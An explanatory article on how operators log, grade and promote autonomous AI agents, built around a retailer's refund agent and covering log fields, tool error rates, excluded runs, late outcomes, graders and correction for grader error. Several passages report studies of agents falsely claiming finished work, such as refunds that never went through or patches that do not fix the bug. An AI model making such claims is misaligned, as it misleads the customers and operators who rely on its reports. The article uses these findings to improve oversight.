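# Logging and promotion criteria for autonomous AI agents

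## What it means to promote an agent on its record

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that produces text and also takes actions, such as looking up records, sending messages, running commands and moving money. The organisation that runs an agent, its operator, often starts it under supervision, with a person approving each action it proposes, and loosens the supervision later. Some operators promote an agent on its record, which means they set a written threshold for its past performance, such as a 99.5 percent success rate over 1,000 runs, and let it do more without asking once it meets that threshold. Demotion means returning the agent to closer supervision.

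### Agents, runs and action classes

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a broader definition, under which an agent is a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and operates and acts in an environment. The broader definition is enough for discussing promotion, because promotion only requires a system whose actions have consequences.

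Agents act through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software, called the harness, lets the model call. In a tool call, the model outputs the name of a function and its arguments (such as "issue refund" with an order number and an amount), and the harness executes the function and returns the result. The harness runs the agent in a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

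A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final state. A run may contain one tool call or fifty, so a percentage of runs and a percentage of tool calls are different quantities, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose a run needs ten tool calls, each call succeeds 99.5 percent of the time independently of the others, and any failed call makes the run fail. Then about 95 percent of runs succeed.

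An action class is a kind of action with similar consequences. Issuing a refund is one class and deleting a customer's account is another. The distinction matters once an agent can change records, because *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) observes that an error can then be an incorrect refund or cancellation rather than an incorrect answer. Some errors are also much harder to undo than others. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says an issued refund may call for compensation rather than a rollback, so it places the decisive check before the money moves.

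Success in one class of action is also very weak evidence of reliability in another. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of an agent that restarts services. Hundreds of clean restarts are no evidence that the same agent can safely rotate credentials (replace the passwords and keys that systems use to log in to each other). Another restart can often fix a bad one, but a bad rotation may lock out the people who would have to fix it. Jarmak therefore wants a separate record for each action class.

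### Why operators don't simply review everything

An obvious way to keep an agent safe is to have a person approve every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked roughly this way, asking its user before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people kept clicking "approve" but stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approved 97 percent of prompts. Anthropic concedes that most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean that users see about 33 prompts for every one they refuse.

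*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) also reports that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic's answer was to have a classifier, an automated filter, judge each action and block those that look harmful. The company says that business customers who adopted this mode ship about 25 percent more code changes. This is a vendor's figure, and the customers who chose the mode may well have been busier teams to begin with.

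Dropping the checks costs money too. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) simulates a customer-service agent in five scenarios, including a routine return, a refund request flagged for fraud and a small goodwill coupon. The mean loss was $302 with no restrictions on the agent, and a fixed cap on its authority reduced that only to $287. The simulation counts losses from refusing legitimate requests as well as from paying bad ones. If it counted only bad payments, the best-scoring control would be one that blocked everything, which would leave the retailer with no business. Five invented scenarios can't predict a real retailer's losses, but the accounting is right, because refusals and delays both cost money.

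How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person reviews its output. Researchers at Princeton suggest that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose output is reviewed. For automated customer service, they treat reliability as a precondition and consider a 90 percent success rate unacceptable if the remaining failures are unpredictable. Promotion moves an agent from reviewed to unreviewed work, so it must meet a higher standard even though its record has not changed.

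Individual users already promote agents on their record without any rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. Digital Watch's summary of the results, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, reports that experienced users shift towards automatic approval but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. A promotion criterion replaces their private judgement with a written condition.

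### Autonomy levels

An autonomy level defines what an agent may do without a person's approval. Feng and colleagues distinguish the levels by the role the user keeps.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | Control the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | Invocation or approval before the agent acts |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any point | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress |
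| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it hits a blocker or a consequential action | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its activity log | An emergency off switch |

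("Operator" is an unlucky name for the first role, since the word more often means the organisation that runs the agent.)

The essay describes how one agent, with the same model and tools, would behave at each level when asked for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user opens a web browser and the agent suggests search queries. At level 3, the agent drafts a research plan, revises it based on the user's comments and asks which literature to read more deeply. At level 4, it shows the plan without asking for comments and stops only for things like a login or an API key, or to confirm the report's format. At level 5, it delivers a finished report without asking the user anything.

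Since the agent's abilities don't change from level to level, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a capable agent ask before every step, or let an agent that can only call a calculator run unsupervised all day. A good record therefore doesn't raise an agent's autonomy by itself. Somebody has to decide that the record is good enough for a particular grant of authority, considering both how often the agent makes mistakes and how much harm a mistake would do.

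The scheme needs adjusting for a refund agent. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In customer support that is the customer, who can't be the one to approve the refund, so a member of staff has to be the approver. Level 5 is also an awkward target for promotion because it leaves the person no control except an off switch, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. A retailer that no longer wants to review every refund probably still wants to be able to step in. It can keep the agent at level 4 and remove refunds from the list of actions that need approval.

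Promoting an agent in that sense means changing the human oversight required for one class of action at a time. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a software team that works like this. Routine updates to third-party code run with no human involvement. Ordinary features get a review at the end, and the agent asks a person questions along the way if the specification is ambiguous. Any change to the login system needs an approved plan first and then review at every step. The team records these settings as explicit decisions and revisits them as it gains experience.

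Other schemes divide the range of autonomy differently. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines five tiers by what the agent does and by who or what takes over when it cannot continue. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) uses four, from advice only to independent action in approved categories. An "autonomous" agent under one scheme may be an ordinary supervised agent under another, so a level number means little unless the scheme is named.

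### The refund agent and the promotion loop

Suppose a retailer's support agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. At first, an employee must approve each refund. The retailer's promotion criterion is an observed success rate of at least 99.5 percent over 1,000 runs, and an agent that meets it may issue refunds without approval. The agent has completed 1,000 runs, with 995 successes and 5 failures.

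Promoting an agent on its record starts with the log. For example, a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent fetches the order, reads the refund policy and proposes a $40 refund. A staff member approves it, and the refund call goes through. The log records the customer's message, the tool calls, any errors, the approval, the model version and the outcome.

Then a grader, which may be an automatic test, a person or another model, labels the run a success or a failure. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, separates three things that such feedback can capture: whether a tool call succeeded, whether the agent completed the task correctly, and whether the interaction achieved the user's goal. These results often differ. For example, a refund call can go through without an error but pay the customer twice what the policy allows. The retailer also needs to decide how to count refunds that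 a staff member corrected before approving them. If it has been counting them as successes, counting them as failures instead would leave the agent with more than five failures, and it would not be promoted.

The agent succeeded in 995 of 1,000 cases, or 99.5 percent, which exactly meets the criterion. One more failure would have lowered the rate to 99.4 percent. The wording of the rule can also change the result. A personal blog, tianpan.co (2026), gives the example of requiring an error rate *below* 0.5 percent on write operations (those that change data), over 500 operations or 30 days, whichever comes later, along with limits on human overrides and unusual behaviour. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.5 percent would not meet that criterion.

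If the retailer promotes the agent, somebody changes a setting so that refunds no longer wait for approval. The record behind that change consists of runs in which the agent proposed refunds and a person made the final decision. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that evidence that a system analyses well does not establish that it can execute alone. Its example is simulated trading, which can support claims about how an agent builds a strategy without fully supporting claims about live markets or irreversible losses.

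Monitoring the agent is harder after promotion. Before promotion, a staff member checked every refund, which gave the retailer a judgement on each run without extra work. After promotion, the log still records each run, but someone has to grade a sample of them or wait for complaints, and a customer who received too much money may never complain. If failures rise, the retailer demotes the agent and brings back the approval step. Several published schemes, including *HAIF* (2026), deliberately make demotion quicker than promotion.

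The 99.5 percent bar in this example is an illustration and does not appear to come from any established standard. The blog's 0.5 percent is also only a suggestion. Better-known cutoffs have no firmer basis. Jarmak discusses a practitioner's idea of promoting an agent once people accept roughly 95 percent of its proposals unchanged, and finds no measurement behind the number.

### What the 995 successes are evidence of

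The retailer's decision depends on the agent's true success probability, which is the unknown chance that it succeeds on a run drawn from a stated set of tasks, such as next month's refund requests. The observed success rate, 995 out of 1,000, is evidence about this probability but can differ from it by luck alone. Suppose the runs are independent and the agent's true success probability is 99 percent, so that it fails twice as often as the bar allows. It would still finish 1,000 runs with five or fewer failures about one time in fifteen, and be promoted. An agent whose true probability is exactly 99.5 percent would miss the bar nearly four times in ten. Confidence bounds, which are limits computed from the data by a method with a known error rate, quantify this uncertainty.

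An agent's record can mislead for reasons other than luck. The true success probability is specific to a set of tasks, and the log may contain mostly simple returns because staff handled the difficult disputes. It is also specific to a system. Jarmak points out that a track record describes one combination of model version, prompts and harness, and that changing any of them reopens the question of how reliable the agent is.

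A single success rate also doesn't show how an agent failed. The rate is 99.5 percent whether the agent's five failures were refunds that were each $3 too high or payments of $3,000 each to fraudsters. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores 15 agents on twelve metrics because one success figure can hide whether an agent behaves consistently from run to run, fails predictably and respects safety constraints. By its measurements, recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability.

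The retailer's record of 995 successes in 1,000 runs exactly meets its rule for ending refund checks. What can the retailer conclude from that record about the refunds that nobody will check?

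## What the log records about each run

A log that records only whether each run succeeded is enough for the retailer to count 995 successes in 1,000 runs. But nobody can use it to re-grade the runs, check whether one version of the agent produced them all, or find out how many other runs the retailer left out.

### One refund, field by field

Suppose the first order lookup in the kettle case times out, meaning no answer arrives within the time the harness allows. The harness tries again and gets the order, and the rest of the run goes as before, up to the approved $40 refund.

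OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for the data software emits about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names for data about model calls and agent runs, so that one company's monitoring product can read the logs of another company's agent. The basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. The span for a whole run has the operation name `invoke_agent`, and its child spans record the model calls and the tool calls (`execute_tool`). The table shows the kettle run, using field names from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* where suitable ones exist.

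| What the retailer needs | Entry for the kettle run | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The customer's message about the cracked kettle | `gen_ai.input.messages` (opt-in) |
| Conversation | `conv_2217` | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Action class | Issue refund | None |
| Agent version | `2026-09-14` | `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Model | The name requested and the name of the model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
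| Prompt | The retailer's standing instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` (opt-in) |
| Tools | Definitions of the order, policy and refund tools | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` (opt-in) |
| Tool calls | Order lookup (timed out), order lookup (worked), policy lookup (worked), $40 refund (worked) | One `execute_tool` span per call, with `error.type` on the failed one |
| Approval | Approved unchanged, with the reviewer's ID and the time | None |
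| Final state | The payment system shows one $40 refund on this order | None |
| Later reversal | Blank until the dispute period ends | None |

The model name in the request can differ from the one in the response. OpenTelemetry's examples are `gpt-4` for the request and `gpt-4-0613` for the response. If the provider replaces the version behind the general name, only the response field shows that later runs came from a different model, and the retailer may have to restart its count. The prompt has no version field, so the retailer can store the full text each time or raise the agent's version number whenever somebody edits the prompt or a tool. Raising the number takes less storage but is easier to forget.

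The retailer has to add the fields marked "None" itself, and a promotion decision depends heavily on them. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, say that the conventions and similar monitoring tools record model calls, prompts, delays and cost, but do not show whether the work is really done. The conventions do now include an evaluation event, which can record a grader's verdict. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added this event along with fields for the details of each tool call.

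The conventions for generative AI are still a draft. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.42.0 of the general conventions, in June 2026, moved them to a separate repository so that their maintainers could work at their own pace. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found the new repository still at the "Development" stage, with no official release as of 21 August, and Datadog's monthly summaries up to October don't mention one. Names can also change between versions. For example, Greptime lists `gen_ai.system` becoming `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37. A saved query for the old name would miss every run logged under the new one, so the retailer should also log which version of the conventions it used.

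The opt-in fields are a harder problem because they hold the text a grader would need to reconsider a refund, and OpenTelemetry warns that these messages are likely to contain personal data. Khan and K S, of Intel, examined the raw logs of 45 coding-agent sessions and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of them. Their prototype stores no message content. This protects privacy, but it would leave the retailer unable to check a disputed label against what the customer wrote. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific computing service that captures content only with the user's consent. For refunds, this could make the logged messages unrepresentative, since customers who consent may have different kinds of complaint from those who refuse. It seems better to keep the messages in a separate store with tighter access and put only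 a reference to them in the main log.

### Three tool error rates

"Tool error rate" can refer to more than one rate. The log below covers five refund runs, starting with the kettle refund.

| Run | Tool calls | Failed calls | What happened | Right refund paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | Order lookup timed out, then worked | Yes |
| B | 3 | 0 | Every call worked | Yes |
| C | 6 | 3 | Refund call failed three times, so the agent passed the case to staff | No |
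| D | 3 | 0 | Refund call worked but paid $80 instead of $40 | No |
| E | 4 | 1 | Policy lookup timed out, then worked | Yes |

The error rate per call is the number of failed calls divided by the total number of calls, which is 5 out of 20, or 25 percent. The error rate per run is the share of runs with at least one failed call, which is 60 percent (runs A, C and E). The error rate per run after retries is the share of runs in which some call kept failing until the agent gave up, which is 20 percent (run C).

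The per-call failure rate also depends on where retries happen. If the refund and lookup tools retry internally and return only the final result, the log contains 16 calls and one failure, and the rate drops from 25 percent to about 6 percent even though the tools are no more reliable.

Monitoring software can accidentally blur these definitions. Honeycomb, which sells such software, advises in its documentation passing the error status of a failed tool call up to the parent span. This helps engineers find faults, because they will notice the timeout when they scan the list of runs. But if the retailer treats every run with an error status as a failure, A and E count as failures although the customers got the right money, and D counts as a success.

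For promotion, the rate after retries is the most useful of the three because it leaves out errors that the agent recovered from. The per-call rate is still useful to whoever maintains the tools, since a rising number of timeouts may be an early sign of an outage. Neither can replace the success rate, because two of the five customers did not get the right refund, and run D does not show up in any tool error rate.

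### Recovered timeouts and wrong refunds

A timeout on an order lookup is harmless once the retry works, because reading an order twice changes nothing. But retrying a refund call after a timeout may pay the customer twice, because the agent gets the same error whether the request never reached the payment system or the system paid the refund and its reply was lost.

Jarmak proposes saving the intended operation, with its own identifier, before the first attempt and reusing that identifier on every retry. When the second request arrives, the payment system should recognise the identifier and return the earlier result instead of paying again. If it can't, someone has to compare the two systems' records to work out what happened. Jarmak also records the task separately from the attempts at it, so the refund log would show one refund with two attempts beneath it, and a status of "unknown" until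 the retailer has confirmed what the payment system did. Recording "success" as soon as the retry returns would hide a double payment.

Run D has the opposite problem, because the software returned no error. The conventions require `error.type` only when an operation ends in an error, and the $80 refund ended normally. A log with a single success flag per call would wrongly show run A as faulty and run D as clean. The retailer needs one field for whether the call returned an error and another for whether the payment system now holds the correct refund. It has to fill in the second from the payment record, because the agent's closing message is weak evidence. Under Jarmak's scheme, an agent's own report can only mark an attempt as ready for checking, and the work counts as complete only once independent evidence supports it.

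Khan and K S measured both gaps in their coding sessions. Their prototype logs each change to a file as proposed, and later as acknowledged, rejected or timed out. Of 3,548 changes, 40 never succeeded, and a log that recorded only the start of each operation would have shown them as done. That is 1.1 percent, more than twice what a 0.5 percent bar tolerates, though file changes and runs are different units. They also looked at 322 to-do items that agents had ticked off after editing code, and found no check between the edit and the tick in 186 of them, or 58 percent. Much of that unchecked work may have been fine, and the rule-based software that classified the items made some errors. Still, an operator who counted ticks as successes would have had no evidence for more than half of them.

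### Which runs count

Suppose the agent started 1,060 runs, and the retailer's figure of 995 out of 1,000 counts only the runs that finished and received a grade. Of the 60 runs left out, 15 ended with staff rejecting the proposed refund, 15 ran out of time, 20 left no final record because the agent or the logging software crashed, and 10 stopped because the customer no longer replied.

| Counting rule | Successes | Runs counted | Observed success rate |
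|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and graded runs only | 995 | 1,000 | 99.5% |
| Rejected and timed-out runs count as failures | 995 | 1,030 | 96.6% |
| Crashed runs count as failures too | 995 | 1,050 | 94.8% |
| Abandoned runs count as failures too | 995 | 1,060 | 93.9% |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row. Nobody knows how the 20 crashed runs ended, so the rate in the third row should be given as a range, from 94.8 percent if all 20 failed to 96.7 percent if all 20 paid the right refund. The agent misses the bar even at 96.7 percent. Without the 60 missing runs it only just met the bar, so a single failure among them is enough to put it below.

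Leaving out the rejected runs does the most damage. Staff rejected those refunds because they thought something was wrong, and after promotion nobody will be there to reject the next one. Leaving out timeouts is easier to defend. If the payment system was down, the agent was hardly to blame, and an engineer comparing two models would be right to exclude those runs. But the promoted agent will use the same payment system, and its customers will wait for their money whoever is at fault. Abandoned runs are ambiguous, since a customer may stop replying because the missing kettle turned up or because the agent was useless. The retailer can report them separately and show the rate with and without them.

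Many exclusions are accidental. If software writes its record only at the end of a run, a run that crashes halfway leaves no record, and long or complicated cases have more chances to crash. Size limits have a similar effect. Some viewing tools read back only 2 mebibytes of history, and 48 percent of the logged data in the sessions that Khan and K S studied lay beyond that limit.

Sampling is another cause. Busy services often save storage by keeping only some of their traces (a trace is the full set of spans for a run), and OpenTelemetry lists the fields that matter most for deciding which to keep. If the retailer kept every trace with an error and a tenth of the others, and all five of its failed runs produced errors, it would keep roughly 105 runs and its failure rate would appear to be nearly 5 percent. This makes the agent look worse, but a policy that dropped the longest traces could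 easily make it look better. A log used for promotion should contain every run, or at least state each run's chance of being kept.

Missing runs are hard to notice from the log alone. *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) notes that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The count therefore has to start outside the log. If the retailer's support desk gives each request a case number before the agent sees it, staff can compare the list of cases with the log every evening and look for cases without an outcome. If an agent crashes and starts the same refund again, the case number shows that the two runs belong to one case, and the retailer has to count both runs.

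Deliberately excluding runs usually looks reasonable at the time. A team that wants its agent promoted reviews the failures and finds that one was a test, another was an infrastructure problem, and a third involved a product the agent was never meant to handle. All of this may be true, but nobody reviews the 995 successes as carefully, and they presumably also include tests and out-of-scope products. The team can avoid this bias by writing down the exclusion rules before the first run, applying them without looking at the outcome, and publishing the number of runs removed under each.

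To help expose quiet edits, each record in Khan and K S's prototype includes a hash, a short code computed from the record's contents and the previous hash. Changing "rejected" to "acknowledged" later would break every hash that follows. The ledger takes up about a fifth as much space as the raw logs. However, the method can't reveal a run that never entered the ledger, and a person who controls the entire file could recompute all the hashes without being detected unless someone else holds a copy of the latest one.

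### Outcomes that arrive late

Some refund decisions look right on the day but wrong a month later. A customer whose request the agent refused may dispute the charge with her bank, or the retailer may discover that a batch of kettles reported as cracked all went to the same fraudster. The log will list these runs as successes until the retailer learns of the dispute or fraud.

This makes the newest runs look better than they are. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 100 runs a week and disputes can arrive up to six weeks after a run. When the retailer checks the agent against the bar after ten weeks and 1,000 runs, the dispute period has ended only for the 400 runs from the first four weeks. If four of the five known failures are among those 400, their failure rate is 1 percent, twice what the bar allows. The other 600 have only one known failure so far, but at the same rate they will end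 up with six. The agent would then have succeeded on 990 of the 1,000 runs, although it was promoted on a count of 995.

The retailer could avoid the problem by counting only runs whose dispute period has ended, but this would delay the promotion by six weeks. If it doesn't want to wait, it can at least publish the rate for the 400 settled runs next to the rate for all 1,000. Even the settled runs will tend to make the agent look better than it is, since customers who were overpaid may not report it.

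A late outcome also has to find its way back to the right run. The bank's notice will carry a payment reference and no conversation ID, so the log needs the payment reference as well. Guessing from dates works poorly. Khan and K S looked at a comparable matching problem, in which one coding session picks up a file that an earlier session produced. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of 24 such pairs, and the typical gap was nearly nine days. (They identified the 24 pairs by tracing the files themselves, so the study can't show how many pairs that method missed.)

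When a dispute succeeds, the retailer should add a dated reversal to the log and leave the original label in place. The reversal corrects the success rate. The original label shows what the retailer knew when it promoted the agent, so that someone investigating the promotion later can distinguish a reasonable decision based on incomplete data from a careless one.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

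The EU AI Act also requires logging for high-risk systems, a category that covers AI in certain regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. An agent that only refunds kettles is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the retailer also let it decide which customers may buy on credit.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents, such as the period of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. It does not require logging of retries, excluded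 runs or a success label, so a log could satisfy Article 12 without containing the information needed to calculate a success rate.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

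None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Six months is a short time to keep the evidence for a promotion. Suppose a retailer promoted its agent in March based on its winter runs and deleted each log after six months. The last of those logs would be gone by September, so if someone found a grading error in November, the retailer would have no logs from which to recount the results.

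## How a run is judged a success or a failure

The log of the kettle case shows that the payment system holds one $40 refund, but not whether $40 was the right amount or whether the customer was entitled to a refund. A grader has to judge both, so the retailer's 995 successes are the runs that its grader passed.

### What an agent's own claim is worth

The easiest label to obtain is the agent's own signal that it has finished, but an agent can send that signal without having solved the problem. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 submitted work in all 250 of its ordinary runs, five for each task, but solved the problem in only 44 percent. Jarmak cites this result from the study's 1,750 runs, which cover all four models and include 750 runs in which Mehta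 tried out changes to the instructions.

A simple dashboard would count submitted patches (proposed code changes), but submitting a patch is only an implicit claim of success. Counting patches would also rank the models wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a patch in only 70 percent of its runs, but it solved the problem in 50 percent, a higher rate than GPT-5's.

Repeating the runs didn't expose the failures either. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs, and none passed the tests. The wrong patches for a task resembled each other, which suggests that the model misread the bug the same way each time. A refund agent that misreads one clause of the returns policy could likewise make the same mistake in every case that clause covers and report success each time.

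Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied explicit false claims of completed actions, such as an agent telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. The runs came from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. In retail, 895 of 4,029 runs failed, and the agent's closing message made such a claim in 47 percent of those failures, or about one retail run in ten. Advani identified the claims by their wording, and human reviewers agreed with 91.5 percent of the 200 labels they checked. In telecom, the agent made such claims in only 3 percent of failures. The simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, which may explain the difference, though the tasks differed in other ways too.

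Agents that test their own work still miss many mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code from the previous ones. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. A refund agent could have the same problem if one run leaves a wrong entry in a customer's record and a later run relies on it.

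An outside check helped even when it gave the agents no details. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try once to repair the failure. The average share of chains the agents completed rose from 51 to 59 percent.

### Four graders for one refund

The retailer could use four kinds of grader on the kettle run.

| Grader | What it examines | A mistake it can catch | A mistake it can miss |
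|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | Payment and order records after the run | A second $40 payment | The agent never verified who the customer was |
| Automated test | Logged tool calls and replies, against fixed rules | A refund issued before the policy lookup | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Human reviewer | The messages, photos and records on the screen | A photo that shows a different kettle | A detail that the screen leaves out or the reviewer skips |
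| Language-model grader | The written record of the run | A reply that misstates the returns policy | A confident claim that a payment went through when it didn't |

A database check doesn't use the agent's wording, so a misleading reply is unlikely to change its result. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on customer records. In one of its runs, the agent's reply, actions and order of steps all passed, and only the check of the final state showed that the agent had gone through the checkout twice.

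Somebody has to specify the correct final state. The designers of a benchmark write it down in advance, but a retailer handling a refund request has only its own records, its policy and the customer's story. Its software can confirm that there is one refund, on the right order and no larger than the price paid, but not the customer's claim that the kettle arrived cracked.

The final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. In *CXBench* (2026), the outcome check for a disputed bank payment confirms that the agent filed the right dispute, and a separate grader checks whether it gave the required disclosures first. Such lapses may be common. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of the successes reported on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) adds written criteria to 30 of its cases for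 requirements that a database check can't verify, such as keeping a hotel's confidential classification from the customer.

Automated tests can pass incorrect work if their rules are too weak. Jarmak describes an audit by Yu and colleagues, who wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had previously passed, and the top score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

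Human reviewers were also stricter than the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches that had passed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The share of patches they would have accepted was, on average, about 24 percentage points below the test score, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Many of the rejections were for basic functional errors rather than matters of taste.

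Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that a test written to validate one change may reject other correct solutions. Some of the GPT-5 patches that failed in Mehta's study may therefore have been correct, since the 44 percent figure also depends on a grader's judgment. When Princeton University used tasks without grading errors, agents' scores for safety and predictability improved almost everywhere.

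Human reviewers can notice things that no rule covers, but they disagree with each other. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1,302 expert-labelled runs on which annotators agreed 89.3 percent of the time. Refund rules are probably clearer than many of those web tasks, but if the retailer's reviewers disagreed about even one run in a hundred, the choice of reviewer could decide whether the agent reached 99.5 percent. The retailer can measure disagreement by having two people grade the same runs separately. It also needs to keep these reviews separate from routine approvals, which staff give under time pressure and for a different purpose.

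### Language-model graders

Language-model graders are cheap enough to use on every run, but their accuracy varies widely. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic graders with human verdicts on 120 tasks. Hand-written code that inspected the software's state agreed with the human verdict on 113, while the language-model grader agreed on 95.

Advani found that confident closing messages mislead models used as graders. The study tested how well five models, given several sets of instructions, separated false claims of success from real successes. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a grader rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random real success, so guessing scores 0.5. No combination scored above 0.65, even when the grader had the full task specification. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, but it needed correctly labelled runs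 for training.

The models Advani used as graders date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones might do better, but the evidence from coding isn't encouraging. When Cuadron and Gupta asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, to judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53 percent of the time.

The grader's design also affects how often failed runs pass. Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested two existing graders for agents that use websites. One passed at least 45 percent of failed runs and the other at least 22 percent, while their own grader passed between 1 and 8 percent. Their grader writes its criteria before it receives the run, because a model that writes them while looking at the run tends to fit them to whatever the agent did. It then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and checks separately for unwanted side effects,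 such as a warranty the customer never asked for. It also used a newer model than the other two, but Rosset and colleagues credit the design for the improvement.

Other graders are too strict. The one in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) passed none of the 60 tasks that people had failed, but it failed 5 of the 20 that people had passed. Adding a second model doesn't necessarily settle the verdict. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two models independently labelled 150 runs and disagreed about the verdict or its cause on 74 of them, which people then had to review.

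To assess a grader, the retailer needs its miss rate (the share of true failures it passes) and its false-alarm rate (the share of true successes it fails). The retailer can't rely on how often the grader agrees with people. If the agent succeeds in 99 percent of runs, a grader that passes every run will agree with a perfect reviewer 99 percent of the time but never catch a failure.

### Correcting the success rate for grader error

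Let *s* be the agent's true success probability, *m* the grader's miss rate and *a* its false-alarm rate. The grader passes a run in two situations. Either the run succeeded and the grader raised no false alarm, which has probability (1 − *a*)*s*, or the run failed and the grader missed it, which has probability *m*(1 − *s*). The expected share of runs that pass, *p*, is the sum of the two:

*p* = (1 − *a*)*s* + *m*(1 − *s*) = *m* + (1 − *a* − *m*)*s*

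Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *a* − *m*)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model graders.

Suppose the retailer's grader misses half of all failures and raises no false alarms, so *m* = 0.5 and *a* = 0. It passed 995 of 1,000 runs, so *p* = 0.995. The corrected success rate is (0.995 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.99, which means the grader caught five of an estimated ten failures.

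False alarms lower the measured success rate, and even a low false-alarm rate has a large effect because nearly all the runs are successes. If the same grader also wrongly failed 0.5 percent of successes, it would pass about 99.0 percent of the 99.0 percent agent's runs, but the figure would be right only because the two errors cancelled. With a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, the same agent would appear to succeed only 97.5 percent of the time.

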